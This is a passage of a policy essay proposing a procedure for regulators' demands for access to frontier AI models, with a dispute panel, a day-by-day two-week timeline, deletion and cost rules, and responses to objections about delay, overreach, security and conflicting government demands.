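The regulator should use the results only for the purpose stated in the demand. If a court annuls the demand, the regulator should not be able to base a fine on the results. There should be an exception for imminent danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Similarly, a regulator could use even unlawfully obtained results to warn people and restrict the model for a few weeks. It would then need new, lawfully obtained evidence to continue the restriction, so the annulment would still have an effect.

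If the developer wins its challenge, the regulator should delete every copy of the disputed material, including any activations and notes that would help someone reconstruct the model, and let an outsider check the deletion against a log. Lawmakers would have to reconcile this with record-keeping rules. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires both the developer and the verification organisation to keep the materials behind an assessment report for at least five years. The obvious solution is to let the developer keep the only archive, under seal. The regulator should also reimburse the developer's costs and pay for any leak from the regulator's systems or those of its experts, even if nobody was at fault.

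Much of this could happen in Europe without a new law. In its access decision, the Commission could set separate deadlines for queries, on-site work and a copy. It could also ask the panel for advice. Making the panel's rulings binding would require amending the AI Act, and the FRONTIER Act would need a new clause before it passed.

### The two-week demand, day by day

Under the proposed procedure, the 14 days in the running example might go as follows.

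| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The regulator serves its itemised demand. The developer freezes the relevant version of the model and lodges its fingerprint with the panel |
| 2 | The developer objects to handing over the weights, offers activations from its own servers instead, and reserves its rights in writing |
| 3 | Evaluators begin testing the unfiltered model on the developer's servers |
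| 4 | The regulator replies to the objection and gives the panel its sealed test plan |
| 5–6 | The panel hears both sides and inspects the room where evaluators could work |
| 7 | The panel rules that evaluators may work with the weights on site but may not take a copy |
| 8 | Work with the weights begins on the developer's premises |
| 14 | The original deadline passes. Had the panel ordered a copy, the developer would have to hand it over now unless a court had suspended the order |

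The panel might reject the offer of activations if the regulator suspects concealment and cannot check which model produced them. Evaluators on site can compare the model with the fingerprint from day 0 and compute the activations themselves.

By day 14, the evaluators have had the unfiltered model for 11 days and the weights for six. They can continue for as long as they need, because the deadline applies only to access. If on-site work proves inadequate, perhaps because the developer's machines are too slow, the regulator can return to the panel with that specific problem as evidence that it needs a copy. It had no such evidence on day 0.

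The week between the ruling and any handover of a copy is modeled on the pause in the European regulation before the Commission discloses a business secret. It gives the developer a realistic chance to reach a judge. On-site work doesn't need the same pause, because an unlawful inspection does less permanent harm than an unlawful handover.

If the panel hasn't ruled by day 7, the evaluators should still start work with the weights on day 8, but no copy should leave the building. Neither side would then get everything it wants from a late ruling. In an emergency, the panel could rule within a day. If the law allows it, the regulator could also suspend the model during the dispute, which would remove much of the danger from delay.

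Suppose a court decides a year later that the regulator had no right to inspect the weights at all. The regulator has no copy of the weights to return, but it deletes what its evaluators took away, refunds the cost of the on-site work and withdraws any fine based on that work. If the developer loses instead, it pays its own costs but no fine, because it obeyed the panel.

### Objections to the design

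A developer with good lawyers could still use the procedure to delay, by disputing every line of the demand and then every new request the evaluators make as they learn more. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope of an audit as problems emerge, which would create more opportunities to object. The procedure should therefore allow a single round of objections on day 2 and give the panel 48 hours to rule on later requests, while all existing access continues. A developer that makes frivolous objections would lose the protection from penalties. These rules would limit delay but not eliminate it, and a very rich company may still refuse to obey the panel and pay the fine, as it can under the AI Act today.

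Regulators may overreach for the opposite reason. If officials lose nothing by asking, a cautious one will ask for everything, and a hostile government could use access demands to punish a company it dislikes. Requiring a reason for each component helps, and so does refunding the developer's costs when it wins. The panel could also publish how often each regulator loses, without naming the companies. Officials who repeatedly demand copies they don't need would then find it harder to persuade the panel. These measures wouldn't stop a government willing to ignore the panel, but it could ignore a contest-first rule too.

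Two days is very little time for a small developer to prepare an objection. A company with 30 employees can't keep lawyers and engineers ready the way a large company can. The panel could give small developers an extra week for disputed components and provide a standard form for objections, and the regulator could pay for the secure room in advance. The developer will usually have some warning, too. According to ECO, Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the first steps in Europe are always requests for information.

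However, the regulator may be the weaker party. The AI Office has few safety specialists among its staff, whose number The New Indian Express puts at about 125 rather than 140. A developer could overwhelm the office with technical arguments that nobody there has time to check. An expert panel would reduce this advantage because its members could judge the arguments, but it could worsen the shortage of specialists by recruiting from the same small group. Khan warns that anyone hiring frontier evaluators will have to take people from the laboratories, and therefore wants strict rules on conflicts of interest and on moving between laboratories and evaluation bodies.

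The European regulation requires outside lawyers and experts who see the Commission's confidential file on a developer's behalf to report any job they take with that developer or with another company on the same markets, during the investigation and for three years afterwards. It does not require this of the independent experts who test the model, though they may learn more valuable secrets. A workable duty should cover both groups.

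Developers will also object that a regulator's computers are easier to break into than their own. They may be right, and Khan calls secure computing for frontier evaluations "a non-trivial procurement and security undertaking". The July regulation provides for no outside check on the Commission's security. On-site work avoids most of the problem, because the regulator never holds the weights. A regulator that insists on a copy should not get one, even if its demand is lawful, unless it shows the panel that its systems are at least as secure as the developer's.

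Several governments might make demands at once. Each demand may be reasonable alone, but every additional copy of the model increases the risk of theft. If each copy has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, and the risks are independent, five copies have about a 10% chance of at least one leak. Governments could instead send evaluators to one secure site, or agree to rely on a joint test. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments could appoint members to the board of the body that oversees auditors, so that its standards are respected in more than one country. More than one regulator might accept a dispute panel with a similar board.

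Sometimes governments' demands conflict. American export restrictions complicated the EU's talks about access to Mythos, and an EU official admitted anonymously that this could happen again, The New Indian Express reports. A European panel couldn't free an American developer from an American export order, and it would be unfair to fine the company for obeying one. The developer should have a defence if it discloses the order as far as the law allows, applies for permission to give the regulator access and offers whatever access remains legal. It should not be able to rely on a restriction that it requested itself. If the defence succeeded, the regulator would still not get its test, and its remaining option would be to keep the model off its market until the test was done.
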